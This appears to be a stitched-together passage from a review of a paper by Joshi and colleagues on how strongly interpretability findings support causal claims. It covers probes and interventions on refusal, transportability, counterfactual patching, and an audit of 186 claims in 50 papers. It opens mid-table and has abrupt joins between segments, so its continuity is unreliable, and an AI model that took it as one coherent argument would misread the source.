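| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the intervention will work on new attacks |
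| For one prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | A claim about that run | A claim about other prompts |

Extending a claim to new inputs requires an argument for transportability, which means that a causal effect found in one setting carries over to another. Moving up the hierarchy is not enough, as the last row shows. For example, someone who finds a direction that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts has to explain how the new prompts differ and why the difference doesn't change the effect.

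They also require evidence that separates the candidates, such as texts where sentiment changes and topic does not. In the two-input example, the input (1, 0) separates them. How much separation is needed depends on the purpose. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions inside it.

Their treatment of counterfactuals is less convincing. They hold that ordinary activation patching cannot establish what a network would have answered on a particular run, because this needs a further model of which factors to hold fixed. That is a real obstacle when studying patients, but researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed and, if it samples its words, with the same random draws. For a claim about activations, the second run is the counterfactual. The objection has more force for high-level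 variables such as "the city's country", where a patch may change other information too and researchers have to decide what should have stayed the same.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Language models did most of the annotation, with human oversight, and the result depends on how the researchers ranked ordinary verbs. For instance, they count "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, though many authors may mean only that a probe can read the information. The figure is better evidence of loose vocabulary than of false findings, and the researchers present it that way.

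Neel Nanda and others prefer to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also work on that task but fail on the real one. They say their framework can be used to predict which changes of input will cause failure, but they leave testing that claim to future work.
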